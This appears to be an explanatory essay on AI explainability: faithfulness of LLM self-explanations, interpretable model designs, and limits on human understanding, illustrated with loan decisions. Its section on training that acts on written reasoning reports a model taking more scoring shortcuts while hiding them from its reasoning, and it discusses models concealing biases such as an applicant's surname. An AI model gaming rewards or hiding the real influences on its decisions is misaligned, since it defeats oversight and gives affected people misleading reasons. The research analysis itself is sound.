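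*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for a change to the input that would alter their answer, which is in effect a contrastive reason. Each doubling of model size roughly doubled the odds that the explanation was faithful. At that rate, a model whose explanations are faithful half the time would reach two-thirds at twice the size and four-fifths at four times the size. A lender can check such an explanation by running the model once on the changed input.

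Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help predict a model's other decisions. Five other models saw a decision about one person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted the decision about someone whose record differed in one or two details. They did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

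$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. For the 18 models tested, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not easily work out.

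Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, explaining that it is better not to intervene when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved the car into the men. The table shows how often explanations misled all five predictors.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
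|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: 15.1% | 32B: 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 12.9% | 27B: 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5.2: 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 8.8% | Opus: 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: 5.8% | Pro: 7.8% |

Mayne and colleagues found that very small models explain themselves worst, but they found no clear relationship between a model's size and the quality of its explanations beyond a modest level of capability. So the evidence does not support a general rule that written reasons become less faithful as models grow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes conflicting findings in this area to differences in methods and models.

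Even a rate of 6% is high for an institution that must explain every decision, and the errors may concern legally important facts. Siegel and colleagues describe a study of eight models on tasks including hiring and loan approval. It found biases involving gender, race, religion and writing style that the models' explanations did not mention.

### Leaving out a reason and giving a false one

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. A model's computation involves far more than a short text can describe, so some omissions are inevitable. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention the hint. But when they replaced some of those texts with dots, the answer changed in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint. In those cases, the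 text had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

The researchers also generated many responses to the same question. With 16 attempts, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in a tag or marked with black squares.

Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a whole text because of one omission. It helps less with a disputed decision, because the omitted factor may be the one in dispute. If a foreign surname contributed to a loan refusal, reasoning that mentions only missed payments could be entirely true and still hide the discrimination. Generating the reasoning 16 times might reveal the surname's influence, but the applicant normally receives only one version.

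### Training that acts on the written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without improving the behaviour it describes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

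Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the training run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260 for example, the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

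This result matters to any institution that wants its explanations to look proper. A lender might try to prevent discrimination by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions an applicant's surname. The model could learn to omit the surname from its reasoning but still use it in the decision, and the stored records would look better.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) argue on behalf of a Google DeepMind safety team that incomplete reasoning can still be very useful. They say that unfaithful reasoning tends to occur on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything. If a task is too hard for that, the model has to write down intermediate results, so the text must contain information about how it reached the answer. They acknowledge that people may still not be able to understand the text, though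 current models usually write in ordinary language.

The measurements on easy and hard questions support this argument. Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning mattered more for long sums than for short ones, and DeepSeek-R1's text tracked its internal progress on graduate-level science. The text may therefore be a good record of the main steps in a long calculation or a complicated legal analysis.

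But even though a graduate-level science problem may take pages to work out, a model can copy the answer from a hint without any reasoning. Similarly, an applicant's surname could tip a close decision without appearing in any step, even if the rest of the file required careful analysis. The argument therefore guarantees some information about the work that the model had to write down, but none about influences that it could act on without writing.

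The argument also doesn't apply to many decisions that institutions must explain, because those decisions are not hard enough. A large model can probably decide, without writing anything first, whether a one-page loan application meets a lender's criteria. As models improve, they will be able to do more tasks this way, unless developers make them rely on written steps. A lender can test the model's stated reasons for such decisions by changing the missed payments or the surname on the application and running the model again.

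## Experiments with models built to be interpretable

A lender that distrusts post hoc explanations can use an inherently interpretable model instead. The usual objection is that such models predict less well. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in a 2001 essay that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. If he was right, institutions have to accept worse decisions to be able to explain them.

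### Breiman's trade-off and Rudin's reply

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was thinking of the wrong simple models. He mostly considered linear models and the trees grown by CART, a program he and others published in 1984. A linear model must change a person's predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age. An additive model can use a curve that falls with age and then levels off, and people can still read it.

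CART picks the questions in a tree by rules of thumb and never checks whether a different combination would make a better tree overall. Rudin reports that newer programs take seconds or minutes to find accurate trees with few questions, even on large datasets. Finding such a tree is a hard computational problem, but a lender has to solve it only once for each version of the model.

### Why noisy data favour simple models

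Breiman himself supplied the main premise of the argument against his trade-off. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as

$$\{f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here F is a class of models, such as all trees of a given depth, and L̂(f) is the share of training examples that model f gets wrong. f̂ is the best model in F, and θ is a tolerance. If the best tree gets 20% of past loans wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 21% wrong.

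The argument starts with noise, the variation in outcomes that the recorded variables cannot predict. For example, a borrower with a perfect record may lose a job and default. Suppose that two models would misjudge 10% and 12% of borrowers without noise, and that noise then reverses a random 20% of the outcomes. The error rates become 26% and 27.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2. The variance of the first model's errors, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

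Higher variance makes a model's results on its training data a worse guide to its results on new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two, whose main term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

where σ² is the largest variance among the near-best models, n is the number of training examples, |R| is the number of near-best models and δ is the chance that the bound fails. An increase in the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises this term by about 46%.

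An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the difference and switch to a simpler class of models. In an experiment with four real datasets, the best tree depth fell as noise increased.

Near-best models make up a larger share of a simpler class than of a more complex one. As decision trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions and found the same pattern in 19 datasets. If a large share of a class is good, an even simpler model may do about as well. Rudin pictures the set of near-best models as containing neighbourhoods of similar models. If simple models can approximate complex ones closely enough, each neighbourhood should contain a simple model.

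The argument makes a good simple model likely, but it does not guarantee one for any particular dataset.

### Where the argument fails

Rudin accepts that the argument does not cover problems without noise. One example is image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair and complex networks dominate. She puts language in the same category, but that is harder to defend, because several words can follow the same text. Predicting the next word is therefore noisy by her definition, yet large networks still do it far better than simple models. Noise alone is not enough for simple models to match complex ones. The simple models must also be able to approximate the good complex ones, and no formula that fits on a page approximates a large language model well.

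Growing datasets may weaken the argument too. In the bound above, a hundred times as many training examples make the main term about ten times smaller, so an analyst has less reason to avoid complex models. Extra variables can also make apparent noise predictable. For example, a job loss looks random in data on past loans alone, but monthly salary payments can reveal it. Even if a lender's simple model is as good as any today, a complex one might outperform it as the lender's records grow.

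The argument also applies only to models trained on real outcomes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that approximating an existing model generally does require trading accuracy for interpretability, because that model's outputs contain no noise. Replacing a complex credit model with a simple one trained on real outcomes may therefore lose less accuracy than using a simple model to explain the complex one.

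When a Rashomon set is large, a lender can tell a refused applicant exactly why its model rejected the application, but an equally accurate model might have approved the loan. Two models that are each wrong about 26% of borrowers could disagree about as many as 52% of them. Semenova and colleagues found that near-best models tend to disagree more when there is more noise. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin recommends looking at the whole set to see which variables are important in every good model and which are important only in some.

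### Evidence from credit scores and power cables

In a reply to Breiman's essay, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported that all his models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well on test data. He tried adding interactions between variables, but nothing beat his additive scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that another researcher at the company had built on the same data. Breiman called the result an exception.

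Rudin had a similar experience from 2007, when she helped predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data. Rudin told Scallan that accuracy then rose well above what the complex models had achieved. Some of that gain presumably came from the corrected data, which might have helped a complex model too.

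Rudin concludes that additive models and small decision trees are enough for most noisy problems with tabular data. She says well-optimised scorecards also match complex models in many applications, and that experiments in 2022 on newer FICO data again found no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But her essay does not give the accuracy gaps, and a neural network from 2001 is a weak baseline by current standards. Small gaps can matter to a large institution. If a complex model were half a percentage point more accurate, a lender making a million decisions would get 5,000 more of them right.

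The evidence is strong enough that a lender that wants a complex model should have to justify it. The lender can train a scorecard, a small tree and a boosted ensemble on its own records and compare them on later loans, which would be more informative than relying on a general rule.

### A layer of named concepts

No simple model can do a language model's work, so some developers make one part of a large model interpretable instead. An ordinary language model turns each token's context into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and uses it to score every possible output token. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, has a layer just before its output that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of concepts before the scoring.

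Guide Labs had to create the concepts before training. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents, and a program grouped similar tags. After filtering and merging, about 33,600 topics remained, and the team added a small number of labels for things like tone. A second model then labelled the passages in the training data, and Steerling learned to detect these concepts while it learned to generate text.

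*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the score of output token y as

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Each k_i is the activation of a labelled concept, K_i is the list of numbers that represents the concept, and W_y is the list that represents the token. The second sum covers concepts that the model forms without labels, and the model has room for about three times as many of these. The residual ε is the part of the hidden state that the concepts do not reproduce. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts.

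Suppose the model has to choose between "refuse" and "approve" for a loan:

| Source of the score | "Refuse" | "Approve" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Formal letters | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unlabelled concepts | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The difference of 2.5 gives "refuse" a probability of about 92%. Formal letters add a lot to the score for "refuse" but don't affect the choice, because they add the same amount to the score for "approve". An explanation that listed only the largest contributions to the chosen word would be misleading here.

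The split is exact and comes from the same run that produces the answer, so an institution could store it for every decision without the thousands of extra evaluations that sampling requires.

Steerling's training also helps explain its outputs in terms of input words. It is a diffusion model that learns to fill in masked tokens, so an input with some words masked resembles its training data. Most other language models have no token trained to stand in for a missing word.

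### The cost in capability

Guide Labs trained two types of model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens, each with and without the concept layer. The runs covered a thousandfold range of computation. The 2026 paper reports a small offset that does not grow with scale. An earlier post by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had similarly called interpretability a "fixed tax".

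The results are better evidence that the concept layer's performance penalty does not grow with scale than that it stays constant. For next-token models, ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it, so the gap between the fitted curves narrows. Guide Labs attributes this to the size of the concept library, which is the same for every model. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but 4% in Steerling-8B, so it handicaps small models most. The narrowing may therefore not continue in larger models.

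Steerling-8B itself ended training with a loss of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the better of two forecasts had predicted. The benchmark comparison at this size uses other developers' models, which differ in data and design as well as in lacking a concept layer:

| Model | Base version, average of seven tests | Instruction-tuned version, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
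| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not listed |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers applies to the base version, which scored 11% below their average. The instruction-tuned version, the kind most people would use, scored 26% below. The peers used two to 16 times as much computation, which could explain much of the difference. They are also small models from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much a concept layer would reduce a leading model's performance.

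### Testing the interpretability claims

Guide Labs chose the four measures that improved with scale, and it offers the model through its own product, Clarity. Three of the measures are also close to things that the training rewards:

| Measure | Better if | Does training target it? | Steerling-8B base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | Yes | 0.002 | 0.002 |
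| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts | Lower | Yes | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the score that passes through concepts | Higher | Indirectly | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it favours, from 1 to 5 | Higher | No | 3.77 | 3.81 |

A model with more parameters and data usually gets better at whatever its training rewards, so improvement on the first three measures is not very surprising. The fourth is the most informative, though a language model assigns its scores. Models without a concept layer have no scores on these measures, so the results cannot show whether ordinary language models become easier or harder to interpret as they grow.

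The trend also depends on the measure used. In the 2025 post, Ismail and colleagues used a different measure of how reliably models detected concepts, and the result stayed flat as the models grew, as did the concentration of each concept's influence on a few words. These findings are evidence against a decline in interpretability, but they do not support the stronger claim that it improves.

The share of 0.876 counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so a model could score close to 1 while using hardly any concepts from the library. In the loan example, 94% of the score for "refuse" passes through concepts, but only 79% passes through labelled ones. Guide Labs could have raised the share to 100% by removing the residual, but kept it because smaller test models lost too much capability without it. The trade-off that Breiman described therefore also arises within a single model.

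The names are not perfect either. In a study of 100 concepts, people looked at the words most closely associated with each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses, a borderline case in 27% and no clear idea in 17%. For a smaller set of concepts, they rated the library's names at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people at 3.50. This is good evidence that many of the names suit the word lists, but the study did not test whether Steerling uses each concept in the way its name suggests.

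A concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem known as concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A "missed payments" concept could similarly respond to an applicant's surname. The concepts' contributions to the decision would still add up exactly, but the applicant would receive a misleading reason.

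The concept layer comes after the layers that do most of the computation. It shows that "missed payments" raised the score for "refuse", but not how the model detected missed payments or why it gave them so much weight. Ismail and colleagues describe a way to score how much each input word contributed to a concept. These scores help explain where the concept came from, but they don't reveal the steps in between. Guide Labs acknowledges that its definition of interpretability covers answering specific questions about an output, not understanding the whole model.

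Changing a concept and observing the output is a more demanding test. Guide Labs did this before the final stages of training by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal activity. The text then expressed the concept more strongly than when the team asked for it in the prompt, but its quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 2. About a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. After the team trained the model to respond to such changes, the scores for both concept expression and quality improved. Guide Labs has released the models, so outsiders can run their own tests.

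### Networks with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's computation readable by removing most of its connections. They trained language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

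The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it on its own. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model had no equally good alternative way to do it.

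One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that a token contains a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's activation over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of language models have passed a test this strict, in which the explanation must predict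 errors on inputs that nobody used to find the circuit.

The researchers studied three circuits, which they hand-picked for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Some concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones had their own explanations, whereas most weights in an ordinary model did not.

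Weight-sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. In the earlier example, two machines running the slower model could make a million decisions a day. A weight-sparse model of the same ability would need roughly 120 to 1,200 machines, even if none of the decisions had to be explained. Gao and colleagues expect that better programs could reduce the extra computation, but they don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

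When the team made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. But they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. They also warn that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and that some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

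The researchers therefore suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Because covering everything a leading model does would take too much computation, they propose training bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests.

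## Arguments and experiments on what people can understand

Lipton pointed out that even a linear regression or a decision tree becomes impossible to understand as a whole once it is large enough. Some writers argue that the same must be true of every sufficiently complex model, because models can keep growing past the fixed limits of the human mind.

### The incompressibility argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

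1. A fully accurate account of a model is at least as long as the shortest complete description of that model.
2. For a large model, even the shortest complete description is very long.
3. People can understand only short accounts.
4. Therefore, every account of a large model that people can understand leaves something out or gets something wrong.

Yampolskiy argues that some AI decisions are incomprehensible, meaning that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of them. He notes that a program could convert any neural network into a huge decision tree made of "if" statements, but that people who could read the tree still would not understand it.

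*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves the premise about accurate accounts using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces something. It shows that any explanation simpler than the model must have some error. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a shorter program that always matched the model would itself be the model's shortest description. But the proof uses error averaged over inputs, so it does not rule out a short explanation that is exactly right about one applicant.

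Suzuki and Wang point out another limit of this kind of proof. Kolmogorov complexity alone sets a minimum length only for explanations of a model that predicts perfectly. It does not show how much longer an explanation must become as an imperfect model improves, so they needed a different method to prove the trade-off between prediction error and length.

### How compressible trained networks are

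Most long strings of symbols cannot be shortened much. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−9) strings are at least ten bits shorter, and each of these can stand for only one of the originals. The share of strings that any method can shorten by ten bits or more is therefore below

$$\frac{2^{n-9}}{2^n}=\frac{1}{512}$$

A network with random weights would almost certainly be incompressible, but a trained network can be described completely by its training program, its dataset and some random starting values. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The dataset takes up nearly all of the description. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an account of how such a network processes images must include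 all of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train many of them.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that people have so far understood only what they could describe compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known short set of rules for strong play, and any small set leaves out much useful information. At the time, researchers had not readily compressed ImageNet networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Reading these at one per second would take 28 hours, and the reader still would not know how the network tells a cat from a dog. Later studies of circuits have explained particular behaviours, such as closing a quotation mark, but have not produced a short account of a whole large network.

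Lillicrap and Kording expect broadly capable systems to be even harder to compress, because much of the knowledge they contain follows no pattern. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones. Nobody could work these facts out from a general principle. This is a good reason to expect a complete description of a language model to be long. However, the facts are largely separate, and someone can explain what balloons are made of without mentioning the song.

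Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason for more optimism. They argue that a network that performs well on new data must have picked up regularities, and regularities make something compressible. But they acknowledge that a shorter description need not be easier to understand. For example, a zip file is shorter than the document it contains, but people can't read it. They therefore only conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

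Lillicrap and Kording suggest studying the training recipe instead, since people already understand it, but this may not go far. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that even researchers with full access to the training process do not understand how it unfolds. The result can depend on small differences in the starting weights, much as a ball placed on the ridge of a roof can roll down either side. It also depends on the data, and each update to the weights affects the next. Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be permanent. However, their argument is about how a network came to have its weights, and a loan applicant can learn why the finished model refused the loan without knowing that history.

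### Short reasons in long models

An incompressible model can still make decisions for short reasons. For example, a balanced decision tree could have about a million end points, with the decision at each one set by a coin toss. Almost certainly, no complete description of this tree is much shorter than a million bits. But the 20 answers on a case's path are a sufficient reason for its decision.

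Conversely, a short model can have long reasons for its decisions, so a model's length is a poor guide to the length of its reasons. Suppose a lender approves applicants exactly when an odd number of 100 yes-or-no variables are "yes". This rule fits in one sentence, but every sufficient reason for a decision contains all 100 variables, because changing any one of them flips the decision.

Researchers have to measure whether a trained network's decisions have short reasons. In tests by Yaacov and colleagues, for example, explanations contained a smaller share of a case's events as the processes became more varied.

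How much an explanation has to include also depends on the question. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every part of it that is relevant to knowing the result, and essentially opaque if human limits mean that person could never know them all. If every multiplication is relevant, a large network is probably essentially opaque to everyone. An applicant who asks what would have led to an approval needs to know much less, but the explanation must still answer that question.

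Kathleen Creel, another philosopher, distinguished three kinds of transparency in 2020. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm as a whole. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm, and run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware used. If a lender's system refuses an applicant because it read a monthly salary as an annual one, an engineer could find the mistake in the record of that run without understanding how the network weighs income in general. The incompressibility argument is mainly about functional transparency.

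Yampolskiy's chess example also shows that whether a decision can be explained depends on what we want to know about it. A program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That proves the move was right but doesn't tell us how the program found it. A loan refusal can't be proved right this way, because nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Layers and shared understanding

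Yampolskiy gives several reasons to doubt people's capacity to understand. One is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully represent a mind that has far more. This proves that nobody can hold every detail of a larger system in mind, but people can often explain why a road is closed without knowing every detail of the city. He also predicts that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored that high. But IQ tests compare people with each other and do not measure what a concept requires.

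People get around the limits of working memory by grouping details. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that working memory holds about seven items, but that one item can stand for several others. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A long explanation could use a few high-level concepts in the same way and let readers look up the details of any of them.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for a whole brain or network. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but each brain cell has its own history, so a few averages would omit most of what matters. They allow that a simplified description might be useful for limited purposes, such as predicting eye movements. Explaining one decision is also a limited purpose, so their objection is weaker there.

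Several people can also divide up an explanation that is too long for one person. For example, the neuron descriptions for one token of the largest Gemma 3 model would take one person 190 hours to read, but 24 people could read them in a working day. They would then have to combine what they had learned. A short summary of each part may be enough if the parts affect each other only slightly, but if they interact strongly, the group could know every part and still not understand the decision.

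### Experiments with two or eight variables

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, to test how much people can take in. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two variables or eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same eight facts about each.

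In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then judged 12 more. For each of the 12, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The second experiment repeated this with 750 other people and lower prices. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published test statistics.

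| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction: two visible weights against the other versions | 0.9 lower | 1.0 lower |
| Error in guessing the model's prediction: eight visible weights against the other versions | 0.6 higher | 0.7 higher |
| Departure from the model's prediction on ordinary apartments: two visible weights against eight hidden ones | No significant difference | No significant difference |
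| Departure from the model's prediction on an apartment it greatly overpriced: visible weights against hidden ones | 0.2 smaller | 0.3 smaller |

People who saw two weights were much better at predicting the model's output. People who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw none, even though they had all the information needed to calculate the output exactly. This comparison was not originally planned, but the result was similar in both experiments.

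A model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1,050,000 in total, which was more than the $726,000 it added for floor area. People who saw these weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not, although seeing the weights might have been expected to help them notice the problem.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw a model, and visible weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Visible weights again kept estimates closer to the inflated prices, by about 0.4 standard deviations, among people who saw no warning,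 but made no significant difference among those who did.

These results support the premise that people can take in only a little, since even eight weights were too many for this task. But the weights are a global explanation. To understand one price, participants had to multiply each weight by the apartment's value for that feature and add up the results. A per-decision explanation could have done this arithmetic for them and shown, for example, how much of the price came from the bathrooms. The experiments did not test whether that would have helped, and they used only one linear model and participants without special training.

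The number of variables also matters less for some tasks. Showing fewer variables helped people predict a model's output, but in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), it did not help people use explanations to choose the more accurate of two models. The number of variables shown had an estimated effect of 0.02 on their success, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

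### Experiments on explanation length

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the explanation. They invented aliens with particular tastes in food or reactions to medicine, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants read rules about an alien and predicted what the system would recommend, checked a recommendation, or decided whether changing a fact would affect the recommendation's correctness. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stop for too long.

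The explanations had up to ten lines of rules. Some also defined new concepts, which are named combinations of conditions. The table shows how each change affected how long people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds longer | 1.2 seconds longer |
| One more term in the result of each rule | 1.6 seconds longer | 2.4 seconds longer |
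| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds longer | 6.0 seconds longer |
| Conditions written out in the rules instead of defined as named concepts | 7.9 seconds shorter | 13.0 seconds shorter |

Extra lines and terms had statistically significant effects in only one of the two settings, but concepts had significant effects in both. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the work, also found that new concepts slowed people down more than added length did.

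None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations probably took more time instead of causing more mistakes. This is evidence against a sharp limit at around seven items. The results are weak evidence about very long explanations, though, because the longest had ten lines and the researchers excluded the people who struggled most with the practice questions.

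The results also complicate the idea of understanding in layers. People were faster when the conditions were written out in full than when they were replaced by named concepts, which were meant to make the rules easier. However, people had to learn each new name for a single question. A loan officer who sees the same concept in hundreds of explanations needs to learn it only once, and the experiments did not measure that benefit.

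The type of question affected accuracy more than length did. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for questions about a changed fact as for predictions in the medicine setting, and less than a fifth as high in the food setting. A refused loan applicant who asks whether a higher income would have changed the decision is asking this harder kind of question. A lender could answer it directly with a contrastive reason instead of giving the applicant rules to work through.

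Participants in these experiments had a reason to study the explanations, but people often have none. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people trusted predictions more readily when given an explanation, often without examining it carefully. They add that when an explanation looks strange, people cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

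People may also fail to understand an explanation because they lack the concepts it uses. Chess can test this because programs have long played better than any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network.

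Other evidence suggests that strong programs also use less familiar ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster strength. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, but this result alone doesn't show whether people could learn them.

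Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such ideas to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. To find the ideas, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the chosen line than in the worse ones, and treated it as a concept.

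The researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. Another AI system had to improve at similar positions after seeing examples of the concept, and the concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

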